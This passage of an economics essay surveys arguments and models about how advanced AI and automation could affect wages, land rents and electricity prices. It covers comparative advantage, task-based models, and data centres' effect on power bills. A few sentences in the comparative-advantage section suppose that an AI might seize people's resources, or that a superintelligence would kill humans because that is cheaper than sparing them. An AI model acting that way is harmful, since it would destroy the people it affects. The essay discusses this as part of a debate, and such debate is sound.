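Now suppose he owns 9 units of material a day. Before the AI existed, he lived on 1 unit and turned the other 8 into 16 staples. With the AI, he can sell those 8 units for 23 staples without working. The AI has made his labour worthless, but he ends up with 44 per cent more staples because he owns the material it uses. The theorem's guarantee holds for him as long as he starts with something besides his labour.

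Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps its own resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, he gets them for half the energy he would have needed to make them, and the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI had the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 2,000 hamburgers. The theorem shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, so the AI could still gain more by taking the person's resources.

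### The argument over Krier's tool

In 2025, Séb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, published a web tool that illustrates comparative advantage. It divides work between ten humans and ten AIs, and shows that total output is highest when the humans work too, even if the AIs are far better at everything. Krier acknowledged in a reply under his post that this is not enough to ensure that humans flourish.

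In *Comparative advantage and AI*, Simon Lermen criticized the tool for fixing the number of AIs at ten, when people can run as many copies as their hardware allows and keep adding hardware. He also objected that humans need food, space and oxygen, and nothing ensures that their work will be worth enough to buy them. The paperclip example supports both objections.

Lermen also objects to the jobs that the tool gives to humans, which include artisan furniture and therapy. He argues that an AI would want neither, so people would have nothing to offer it. Whether that matters depends on who the customer is. If humans own the AIs, the buyer of a handmade chair is another human, perhaps one who has grown rich from AI. If AIs own property and want nothing from people, people can still make chairs for each other, as long as they still have enough land and timber.

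Even a willing human buyer may not pay well. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines trying to sell a billionaire a single cookie for $77. The billionaire must expect more than $77 worth of pleasure from it and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Handmade furniture meets the second condition only for buyers who insist on a human maker. Restrepo doubts that this preference would extend very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He allows that matching the human touch might take so much compute that people keep some of this work.

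Krier's defenders replied, among other things, that he was writing about AGI, whereas Lermen was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On this view, comparative advantage is a reasonable response to predictions that the next generation of models will cause mass unemployment. Lermen answered that the tool has a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGI section includes AIs a thousand times better at research.

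Other commenters disputed Lermen's claim that powerful groups don't trade with much weaker ones, for which he had used ants and Native Americans as examples. They replied that European colonists traded with Native Americans for furs and deerskins on a large scale, and that wampum, Native American shell beads, was at times legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen maintained that the trade was minor compared with the theft.

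The defenders argued that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot make or keep an agreement. One commenter suggested that if mosquitoes could, supplying them with stored blood would take fewer resources than eradicating them. An opponent replied that humans use far more land and energy than a superintelligence would need to kill them, so it would use fewer resources by killing them than by sparing them. The mosquito example shows that a large difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade, but it offers less reassurance that the terms would be good for the weaker side.

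*On comparative advantage and AGI* falls between the two camps. It argues that Lermen attacked a view nobody held, but agrees with him that comparative advantage won't ensure that people can eat. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone gets paid. As evidence, the essay cites Africa today, where around 20 per cent of people are undernourished and 78 per cent, or about a billion, cannot afford a healthy diet, although presumably nearly all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

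Lermen responded that the conditions for comparative advantage would not hold, because an AI could always get more by doing the work itself than by paying a person. The essay's author replied that comparative advantage almost always applies in theory, but that this doesn't matter because wages can still fall to zero. The paperclip example supports the author on this point, since the man has a comparative advantage in staples throughout and it never gets him hired.

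The two sides therefore disagree much less about economics than the tone of their exchange suggests. The essay concludes that they mostly differ about what AI will be able to do and how cheaply. If AI becomes cheap enough and capable enough at every task, the price of human labour falls towards zero, and Smith's optimism depends on AI never becoming that cheap. One reader of *On comparative advantage and AGI* was optimistic even in that case, because a 10 per cent tax on an economy a hundred times the size of today's would raise ten times what the world now produces.

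Lermen thinks people have jobs today because they still have an absolute advantage over AI in a shrinking number of tasks. If he is right, current employment is weak evidence for the optimists, because few workers yet depend on comparative advantage alone.

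## When do wages fall while output rises?

If machines could do every kind of work, wages might rise, stay flat or collapse, and economists have models of each outcome. Trammell examines these possibilities in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He defines full automation as the point at which AI and robots can produce everything people like to consume without human help, for less than people now earn for their part in producing it. He assumes that the machines get built in large numbers and that human workers don't become more productive for other reasons in the meantime.

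In the simplest version, the answer depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines substitute for people. With perfect substitution, a fixed amount of capital always does the work of one person, however many machines there already are. With imperfect substitution, machines could still run the economy alone, but a person's help becomes more valuable as machines multiply. Trammell's table shows whether wages rise (+), fall (−) or could do either (?):

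| | Imperfect substitution | Perfect substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | ? | − |
| Constant returns to scale | + | ? |
| Increasing returns to scale | + | + |

His example of imperfect substitution with constant returns is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where A and B measure how productive capital and labour are. Suppose there is one worker and B is 1. If AK rises from 4 to 100, output rises from 9 to 121 and the wage from 3 to 11, although the labour share falls from 33 to 9 per cent. The machines would produce 100 without her, so nobody needs the worker, but she is worth more to them than before.

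If machines substitute perfectly for workers and returns to scale are constant, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. The wage equals B however many machines there are, and B could be above or below the old wage. With increasing returns, extra machines raise wages, as a larger population would.

Decreasing returns have the opposite effect. If output is √(AK + BL) and AK rises from 3 to 99, output rises from 2 to 10 while the wage falls from 0.25 to 0.05, much as it did on the grain field when the robot arrived. The remaining question mark is for decreasing returns with imperfect substitution, where crowding lowers wages, complementarity raises them, and either effect can be larger. If we add crowding to the first formula by lowering its exponent from 2, wages still rise as long as doubling every input raises output by more than about 41 per cent.

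Under constant returns, a worker's pay need not fall when a robot can do the same work using a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work is worth a lot, so the owner of the power plant charges a lot for it. Many people doubt that anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do their work for the price of a kilowatt-hour, and Trammell thinks they are assuming decreasing returns without realizing it. Their intuition comes from single industries, where doubling production pushes down the price of the product, but it doesn't automatically apply to an economy in which everything doubles.

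The table also treats all workers as interchangeable. If machines complement a few people and perfectly replace the rest, those few can gain enormously while almost everyone else's pay falls, even under constant returns.

### The price of a robot

When robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages can fall while output rises, as a version of another of Trammell's examples shows. Suppose output is √(E × N), where E is equipment and N is the number of workers, human or robot. One person with 25 units of equipment produces 5 and earns 2.5. Then someone invents a robot that works exactly as well as a person and takes 4 units of equipment to build. Firms convert equipment into robots until each worker has 4 units to work with. Output rises to 7.25 and the wage falls to 1.

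If the robot took 100 units to build, nobody would build one yet. The wage would keep rising as equipment accumulated, until it levelled off at 5 when the person had 100 units to work with. So even a perfect replacement for human labour can leave wages twice as high as they were, if it is expensive enough compared with the equipment that workers use. A general fall in the price of capital doesn't change that relative cost, because robots and equipment become cheaper together.

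### When capital leaves the workers

The table seems to promise that wages rise if returns are constant and people still complement machines a little. Trammell finds that economists are especially prone to this conclusion, and that it is wrong, because it treats capital as a single thing. Some machines help people work and others work alone, and owners can move their money from one kind to the other. His example has two sectors:

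Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

A fraction z of the capital works alongside people. The rest works alone, and each unit of it produces A. Take α = 1/2, B = L = 1 and K = 10. Owners move capital between the sectors until it earns the same in both. A unit working alone earns A and a unit working with people earns 1/(2√(zK)), so the amount left with people is

zK = 1/(4A²)

The wage is half of √(zK), which comes to 1/(4A). Better machines in the sector without people therefore lower the wage in exact proportion.

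| Productivity of capital working alone (A) | Capital working with people | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 100.03 | 0.025 | 10 |

When A rises from 1 to 10, output grows almost tenfold and the wage falls by 90%. The worker is as capable as before, but nearly all the tools she used to work with have been moved to more profitable uses.

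This economy has constant returns to scale, as Caselli and Manning's proof that better technology raises wages requires, but it doesn't meet their assumption of a constant interest rate. In their economy, extra saving would bring the return on capital back down. It wouldn't here, because a unit of capital working alone earns A however many units there are. If people saved until they had 1,000 units of capital instead of 10, output would rise to about 10,000, and the wage would still be 0.025.

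Better tools for people would help wages. If B can also change, the wage is B/(4A), so human productivity has to grow as fast as A just to keep pay level. Trammell writes that wages rise if the two grow at the same rate, but his equations support this only when α, capital's share of income in the sector that employs people, is below one half. He is still right in his broader conclusion that wages depend on how much faster technology improves for machines that work alone than for machines that people use. In a reply to Barnett, who is pessimistic because of decreasing returns, Trammell said he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this movement of capital.

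### A wage capped by compute

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, models the economy as a set of tasks. In his model, AGI means that a finite amount of compute can do a unit of any task a person can do. He calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless more of the task is done or it becomes infinitely valuable. Energy, food, logistics and science are likely examples. He calls a task supplementary if the economy could grow forever while the amount of that task stayed fixed, and suggests that design, customer support and academic economics might qualify.

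His main result is that once compute can do every bottleneck task, the contributions of people and compute to output add together instead of multiplying. An invented economy with 100 people and two tasks shows the change. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of the two tasks done. One unit of compute can replace one person on any task it can do.

| | Output | Wage | Labour share |
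|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 units of compute that can do only one task | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 units of compute that can do both tasks | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the middle row, only people can do the second task, so the large amount of compute in the first makes each person very valuable. In the last row, a person counts as one of 10,100 units of compute. Output is half of that total, so each person adds 0.5. Restrepo proves that the same switch from multiplying people and compute to adding them occurs with any production function that has constant returns.

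Wages therefore converge on the value of the compute needed to replace a person. People choose the work that saves the most compute. If replacing a person on the second task took 4 units of compute instead of 1, everyone would do that task and earn 1 instead of 0.5.

The cap also applies to supplementary work that only humans do. If its pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it, firms would automate it. They don't because enough people do this work to keep its pay below that level.

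As compute grows, the labour share goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would supply about 10^28, a negligible part of that total. But this may be far off. He uses a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers, which equals a thousand brains at 10^18 operations a second, or a hundred thousand at 10^16.

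#### Are workers better off than before?

Pay can rise while labour's share of income shrinks, and Restrepo claims that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. He imagines moving 1 per cent of the workforce into a zone without AI, where they work as people used to. Under constant returns they produce 1 per cent of the old output, and if people were once the only input, that equals 1 per cent of the old wages. If they earned less than this outside the zone, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least this much outside.

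The invented economy is consistent with this, since the wage is 0.5 in both the first row and the last. But the middle row, which looks more like the present, is a problem. Restrepo starts from an economy in which compute does no work, whereas ours already uses a great deal of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a published response to his chapter. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and cite research by Autor and Thompson which found that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

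The zone also stops working if we start from the middle row. To live as before, each person in it would need 100 units of compute, and the person and the compute together would produce 10. Once compute can do both tasks, those 100 units earn 50 elsewhere, so the zone couldn't afford to rent them. The price of compute has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, and adding more compute won't lower it. The same assumption fails in Trammell's two-sector case.

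Restrepo also acknowledges that his argument is weaker if production needs another finite input, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and shows that the combined income from wages and such inputs would still rise. That combined rise is reassuring only for people who own some of the inputs. Thompson and colleagues reply that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour to restore the original result.

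They also question constant returns on the consumers' side, because people spend differently as they get richer. They doubt that workers would still receive their marginal product if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power. No model in this section can address that worry, because all of them assume functioning markets.

#### The way there

Even if Restrepo is right about the beginning and end of the transition, workers could be worse off in between. In his model, if AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some workers lose income for a while. If compute is plentiful and new abilities arrive one at a time, firms adopt each one immediately, and wages jump up or down. Workers whose last unautomated task is automated this way always take a pay cut, because until then only they could do something the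 economy needed. The fall from 5 to 0.5 in the table is a cut of this kind.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, which may come slowly. They report that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year. This evidence makes the transition matter more, though it is consistent with Restrepo's account of the end state.

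Wages can keep growing even after they reach the cap. In Restrepo's model, when AGI also does scientific research, everything becomes more productive over time, including people. The rate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a middling value for that (β = 2 in his notation) and compute growing by 20 per cent a year, his equations give annual growth of 30 per cent in output and 10 per cent in production workers' wages. Those wages double about every seven years, even as labour's share of output falls towards zero.

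### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as automation spreads. They rank all tasks by how complex they are for a machine and assume that the simplest become automatable first. Capital or people can do the automatable tasks, but only people can do the rest. Every task is necessary, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another.

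In one of their illustrations there are 10 units of capital for each worker. Their formula gives these values as automation advances:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Automation raises wages until about 83 per cent of tasks are automated. Plentiful capital takes over one task after another, and people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which pay well because they hold back output. But the same number of people are crowding into fewer and fewer tasks, and beyond that point the crowding outweighs the gains from automation and wages fall. By 91 per cent, workers have moved into tasks that machines also do, and a person earns no more than a unit of capital. The wage has by then fallen by 85 per cent, while output has grown by more than a quarter.

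Wages start to collapse while machines still cannot do a sixth of all tasks, so a worker in this economy could point to many tasks that only people can do even when the collapse was near. She would also have seen decades of accurate evidence that automation raises pay, but that evidence would not have helped her predict the collapse.

The turning point comes later if there is more capital per worker, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate several versions of it:

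- When machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both keep growing, with output rising about 2 per cent a year.
- When machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes 5 years, they collapse after about 3.
- When a burst of automation leaves a long tail of very hard tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

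After full automation, no amount of saving can restore wages, for the same reason as in the two-sector case. If production also requires an input in fixed supply, such as land, capital accumulation stalls and wages fall even if some tasks are never automated. Automating research, however, can make wages grow again after a collapse by making everything more productive, though Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to slow this growth eventually.

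They also consider holding automation back on purpose, either by reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, or by slowing its pace throughout. Wages would then keep growing. The lost output is small at first, but it eventually comes to nearly everything the economy could have produced.

#### How far would they fall?

The direction of these results seems more trustworthy than their size. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation cuts the wage from its starting value of 1.40 to 0.50, a fall of 64 per cent. But they assume that one unit of capital does the work of one person, which makes a robot cheap, costing about half of annual output per worker. If replacing a person takes five times as much capital, and the model is refitted to the same starting wage and labour share, the wage falls by only about a fifth.

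Trammell makes a similar criticism of Korinek and Suh's estimate of where wages would settle if capital became a perfect substitute for labour and as little else as possible changed. According to his footnote, they fitted a standard production function to today's economy by adjusting two numbers, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for the weight of each input. They then changed the first number to represent perfect substitution, kept the second fixed, and found a low wage. Trammell objects that keeping the second number fixed is arbitrary. They could just as well have held the difference between the two numbers constant, and different choices could produce almost any wage. He says Korinek agreed in discussion that the choice had no particular justification.

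This undermines the claim that wages would settle at a low level, but it doesn't affect the rise and fall in the table, which follow from people crowding into fewer tasks. How low wages would end up depends on what it costs to build and run a machine that can replace a person, which nobody can determine from today's production data.

### When more capital brings more automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, the pace of automation doesn't depend on the amount of capital, and extra capital always helps workers. Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, questions whether automation and capital are independent. He confirms the textbook result that more capital raises wages if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and technology stays the same. But an economy with more capital has more reason to develop and adopt capital-intensive techniques, which may reduce the need for workers.

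One of his examples has a single number θ, between 0 and 1, for how automated production is:

Y = (1 − θ) L^(1−θ) K^θ

With 3 units of capital per worker, the most productive θ is about 0.09 and the wage is 0.91. If capital rises to 7 units per worker and θ stays the same, the wage rises to 0.99, as in textbook models. But with that much capital, θ = 0.49 is more productive. After the economy switches, output per worker is 32 per cent higher than it was with 3 units, but the wage has fallen to 0.68. Above about 7.4 units per worker, more capital raises wages again because little work is left to automate.

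The result in the example depends on one firm developing the technology while other firms do the hiring. Acemoglu shows that extra capital could not lower wages if each employer chose its own techniques and that choice affected no one else. The assumption that developers and employers are separate seems a fair description of AI, which a few developers build and many employers use.

His article ends with a growth model in which wages and capital keep rising together, as they did for most of the twentieth century, because technology also keeps making workers more productive. In that model, though, a permanent increase in saving leads to more automation, pushes wages below the path they would otherwise have followed, and permanently slows their growth. So in the argument about AGI, we can't assume that savers will build enough capital to keep wages up, even while machines still require human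 labor.

### Lower pay with everyone employed

Most of these models have no unemployment, since wages adjust until everyone has work. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines how this might happen inside firms. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and they present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The product requires both skills, so a coder working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8 because her writing is weak. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Coordinators score 1 at both skills, but they make larger teams work better. The fourteen people form two firms of seven, in which each specialist earns 4.15 and each coordinator earns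 2.41.

Now an AI arrives that is about as good as the average person working alone and costs 1 per copy. The human teams are still far more productive than teams of AI copies because they combine different strengths, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. But specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30. People had earned a premium because buyers wanted more of the product than fourteen people could make. Anyone can run more copies of the AI, so AI firms enter the market until the price of the product falls to their cost of making it.

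How much poorer this makes them depends on what they buy. Wages here are measured against the cost of running one AI copy, and on that measure the product's price works out as falling from 0.30 to about 0.20. A specialist's pay therefore still buys about 14 units of the product, while a coordinator's buys about 6 instead of 8. If their rent hasn't changed, both are worse off. The example fits Trammell's remark that cheap machines lower pay in the particular line of work they enter, but it covers only two markets, so it can't show whether wages in general would fall.

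Further improvements in AI change who loses. If the AI becomes better than every human at both coding and writing but no better at coordinating, coordinators earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39. To study job losses, Imas and colleagues then raise what people could earn outside these firms from 0.25 to 1. When the AI's skills improve gradually, a firm that mixes people and AI replaces its specialists a few at a time. But when the AI's skills stay fixed and its ability to coordinate improves, all twelve specialists keep working until AI teams become cheaper than human ones, then lose their jobs at once, so no one could have predicted the losses from earlier employment figures.

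## What happens when AIs bid for land and energy?

A growing economy can make someone destitute most directly by raising the price of something in fixed supply, such as land. Every AI, robot and factory uses land and energy, so as machines multiply, their owners bid up the price of both. Food and housing also require land and energy, so a person who owns neither has to bid against the machines' owners with a wage that the machines may be pushing down.

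### A thousandfold expansion

Barnett's formula for an economy with land can put numbers on this. Take

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

and start from an income of 100, of which workers receive 60, owners of capital 30 and landowners 10. AIs that can do any job then join the workforce until it is 1,000 times as large, and capital also grows 1,000-fold. Land (W) and technology (A) stay as they were.

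Output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501. Labour still receives 60 per cent of output, but 1,000 times as many workers now divide that share, so each wage falls by half. Humans' total wages drop from 60 to 30, while land rent rises from 10 to about 5,012. Productivity (A) would have to double to bring wages back to their old level.

Even then, workers could not afford the land they used to live on. The wage divided by the rent of a plot is

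(0.6Y/L) / (0.1Y/W) = 6W/L

and A doesn't appear in it. With 1,000 times as many workers on the same land, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however productive everyone has become. Suppose households used to spend 5 per cent of their pay on the land under their homes and the land that grew their food. The same land would now cost 50 times their pay. Better technology could still help them, but only by letting them live on much less land.

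### How much does land matter?

The example supports Trammell's point that natural resources do little to hold down wages near present conditions, because they earn a small share of today's income. In the example, land earns 10 per cent of income, and a tenfold expansion lowers wages by only about a fifth. Lowering them by 90 per cent would take a ten-billion-fold expansion. Fairly ordinary technical progress could, for a long time, raise wages faster than the expansion lowers them.

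But the formula also assumes that landowners always receive 10 per cent, which amounts to assuming that firms can make do with less land fairly easily as it gets more expensive. If they find it harder, the landowners' share grows as the economy fills up. One formula with this property is

Y = 100 / (0.9/X + 0.1/W)

where X combines labour and capital, and both X and W start at 1. Labour receives two thirds of what X earns, so this economy also begins with 60 for workers, 30 for capital and 10 for land. The same thousandfold expansion then has very different results:

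| | Start | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 50,119 | 991 |
| Humans' total wages | 60 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Land rent | 10 | 5,012 | 982 |
| Land's share of income | 10% | 10% | 99% |

In the second economy, output grows almost tenfold and wages nearly disappear. So the small share of income that land earns today is weak evidence about what it would earn in an economy a thousand times larger. The historical record supports the optimists, since land's share of income fell as countries industrialised and found ways to get more out of each acre. Barnett examines whether that could continue.

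### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett begins with the short-run argument that if AIs multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they work with, each extra worker will add little and wages will crash. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and slow permitting. He calls this version of the argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AIs would also help to build the equipment and invent better technology.

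He argues that invention can't continue at a steady rate for ever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^129, which is far more than the atoms in the observable universe. For a while, a growing population of AIs may make discoveries fast enough to raise wages despite scarce land. Eventually discoveries slow down while the AIs keep multiplying, so wages fall, as they did when human populations outgrew their farmland.

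In those pre-industrial economies, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AGI removes this limit, because owners will keep adding AIs as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Wages can then sink to the AI's running cost, which may be less than a human needs to stay alive. Barnett expects it to be less even if AI hardware is no more energy-efficient than a human body, because people get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI would get more done with the same energy.

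Humans are at a further disadvantage because farming captures less of the sun's energy than solar panels do. Crops turn roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight on a field into food, while solar panels turn roughly 20 per cent into electricity, so an AI that uses as much energy as a human body needs only a twentieth of the land. If competition pushed a person's wage down to what that AI costs to run, excluding hardware, she could rent only a twentieth of the land needed to feed her.

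Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his own guess rather than the output of a model. Because he believes we are still far from the physical limits to invention, the 20-year figure must rest mainly on his short-run argument, which he trusts less than the argument about those limits. The 100-year figure depends on how quickly AI researchers would use up the remaining discoveries, which nobody knows. He has already allowed for things that might keep wages up, including laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AIs with management and government.

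His forecast covers only wages. He remains broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could have other income, although he doesn't rule out that they might lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution.

### Crawford's reply

In *The future of humanity is in management*, which he also posted on the Progress Forum in January 2025, Jason Crawford called Barnett's article bad. He complained that it described people unable to afford food and mentioned only at the end that Barnett was an optimist. He also found the scenario hard to believe, asking who the customers would be if AIs did all the work and nobody else had any money.

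In the thousandfold expansion, though, humans' wages make up only 30 of the 50,119 in total income, so the owners of land, capital and AIs can buy nearly everything, and firms would lose almost no sales if workers bought nothing. Like Noah Smith, Crawford also counts on governments to intervene, in his case through massive welfare programmes.

Crawford has a better objection to Barnett's counting AIs as labour. Power looms replaced weavers, yet economists treat looms as capital, and adding capital has historically raised wages. If capital grows 1,000-fold in the first formula while the workforce stays the same, humans' total wages rise almost eightfold, from 60 to 477, instead of falling to 30. So the underlying disagreement is about how long machines will depend on human workers. Crawford thinks they will for quite some time, with engineers leading teams of virtual engineers, writers editing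 virtual journalists, and many more people able to run companies.

But he accepts that an AI might one day be good enough to be chief executive. He expects that people would then oversee it as owners, something like a board of directors, and live on what they own. This greatly weakens his objection to a forecast about wages after AGI, and Barnett also expects people to live partly on investments.

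Crawford considers the argument about limits to invention absurd, because a civilisation that had reached those limits would have colonised the galaxy and could meet every need without effort. That describes how much such a civilisation could produce, whereas Barnett asks what a person who owns nothing but her labour could buy. Her neighbours could afford to help, since in the first formula a tax of 0.6 per cent on land rent would replace the 30 that workers lost. Keeping workers in their old homes and fields would cost far more. If they used to spend 5 per cent of their pay on land, they occupied 30 per cent of all land, and renting that much now would take 30 per cent of all land rent.

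### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. They used about 4.5 per cent of the electricity in the United States in 2024, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, projects that they will use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. Because companies own them and sell their services to people, these data centres are very different from self-supporting AIs. Unlike the supply of land, the supply of electricity can grow as firms build more power stations, but building takes years, and supply is nearly fixed until the new plants open.

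More demand can raise or lower the price of electricity. Suppose a grid has $60 of fixed costs, sells 1,000 kilowatt-hours and spends 4 cents generating each one, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 200 kilowatt-hours, and the grid has to run more expensive plants, which raises the average cost of generation to 4.5 cents. If the existing plants and wires can handle the extra demand, fixed costs fall to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone pays 9.5 cents. If the grid needs another $30 of plants and wires and all customers share the cost, everyone pays 12 cents.

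Up to 2024, new data centres seem to have usually lowered electricity prices in the United States. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compared American states from 2015 to 2024. Because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, the study used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate the effect of data centres. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres follow the cables. Once the study allows for population and economic output, the plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres. By this method, 10 per cent more data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 per cent.

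Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres cut the average household's electricity price by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. That figure may be too high, because it applies an estimate from the whole decade to those five years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 implies a cut closer to 3 per cent, and simpler comparisons within states find almost no effect. Data centres probably did not raise household prices on average before 2025, but it is less certain that they lowered them much.

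The study ends just as the AI building boom begins, which Latitude Media considers the study's biggest weakness. In 2024 the grid still had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that backlogs for gas turbines and shortages of transformers have since made new supply more expensive, which could reverse their result. A collapse in demand for AI could also reverse it by leaving other customers to pay for power plants that nobody needs.

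#### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

American electricity prices rose by 2.5 per cent in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, according to Storrow's *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (2026). The average household price that year was about 17.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Latina Lista's *Why Do Data Centers Get a Grid Discount That We Can’t?* (2026) cites an official forecast of 18.2 cents for 2026 and 18.7 for 2027.

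The best-documented case is PJM, the company that runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks in a future year. An independent market monitor then estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) provides the prices below, and *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (Hammer) provides the monitor's estimates.

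| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion |

A temporary cap held down the last three prices. Hammer reports that the latest would otherwise have been $554.72.

Most of this cost comes from planned data centres that haven't been built yet. They accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM has to secure power for the demand it forecasts, so households can start paying for a data centre before it opens, and they will have paid for nothing if the developer cancels it.

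Other factors also raised prices. Hammer mentions that PJM lost more than 9 gigawatts of capacity to plant closures between 2023 and 2025, that new rules gave wind and solar less credit, and that new plants faced delays in connecting. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, argues that data centres have become an easy target for blame, and that electrification and returning factories also add to demand. The monitor's estimate is consistent with all of this, because it compares the actual auctions with ones in which data centres were absent and everything else was unchanged. Supply was so tight that removing almost any large source of demand would have lowered the price a lot.

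The effect on household bills is much smaller than the jump in auction prices suggests, because the auctions make up only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are themselves only part of a bill (PJM, 2026). In the first seven months of 2026, data centres added about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through the auctions, or 9 per cent of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure excludes data centres' effect on the price of the electricity itself and on the cost of power lines. Still, a typical bill from one New Jersey utility rose by $26.87 a month in June 2025. The state regulator named the auction as the main cause but did not work out how much of the rise was due to data centres.

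#### Who pays for the new power lines?

Rules for sharing costs also affect what households pay. A Cornell University study of four large American grids, published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, found that data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025 but paid 38 per cent of it, leaving other customers to pay $5.13 billion. According to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, utilities often divide such costs by past consumption, and a data centre that has not been built yet has none. The study also found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 15 per cent in Virginia and 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, but found no clear increase in New York or New England.

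Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but received bills for more than $16 billion, according to Drudge Retort's *Where Rising Energy Costs from AI Data Centers Land Hardest* (2026). Data centres underpaid by only $5.13 billion, so they can't account for most of that gap of over $12 billion. Households must also have been covering costs that other customers caused.

Large users can also reduce their share by using less power at peak times. Texas divides transmission costs partly according to how much power each customer draws when demand peaks. Latina Lista cites an estimate that a large data centre there could avoid $33.4 million in charges by leaving the grid for a single hour a year, if it guesses the right hour. Cutting peak demand does reduce the need for new plants and lines, as the industry argues, but it doesn't reduce the cost of existing lines, so other customers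 have to pay what the data centre avoids.

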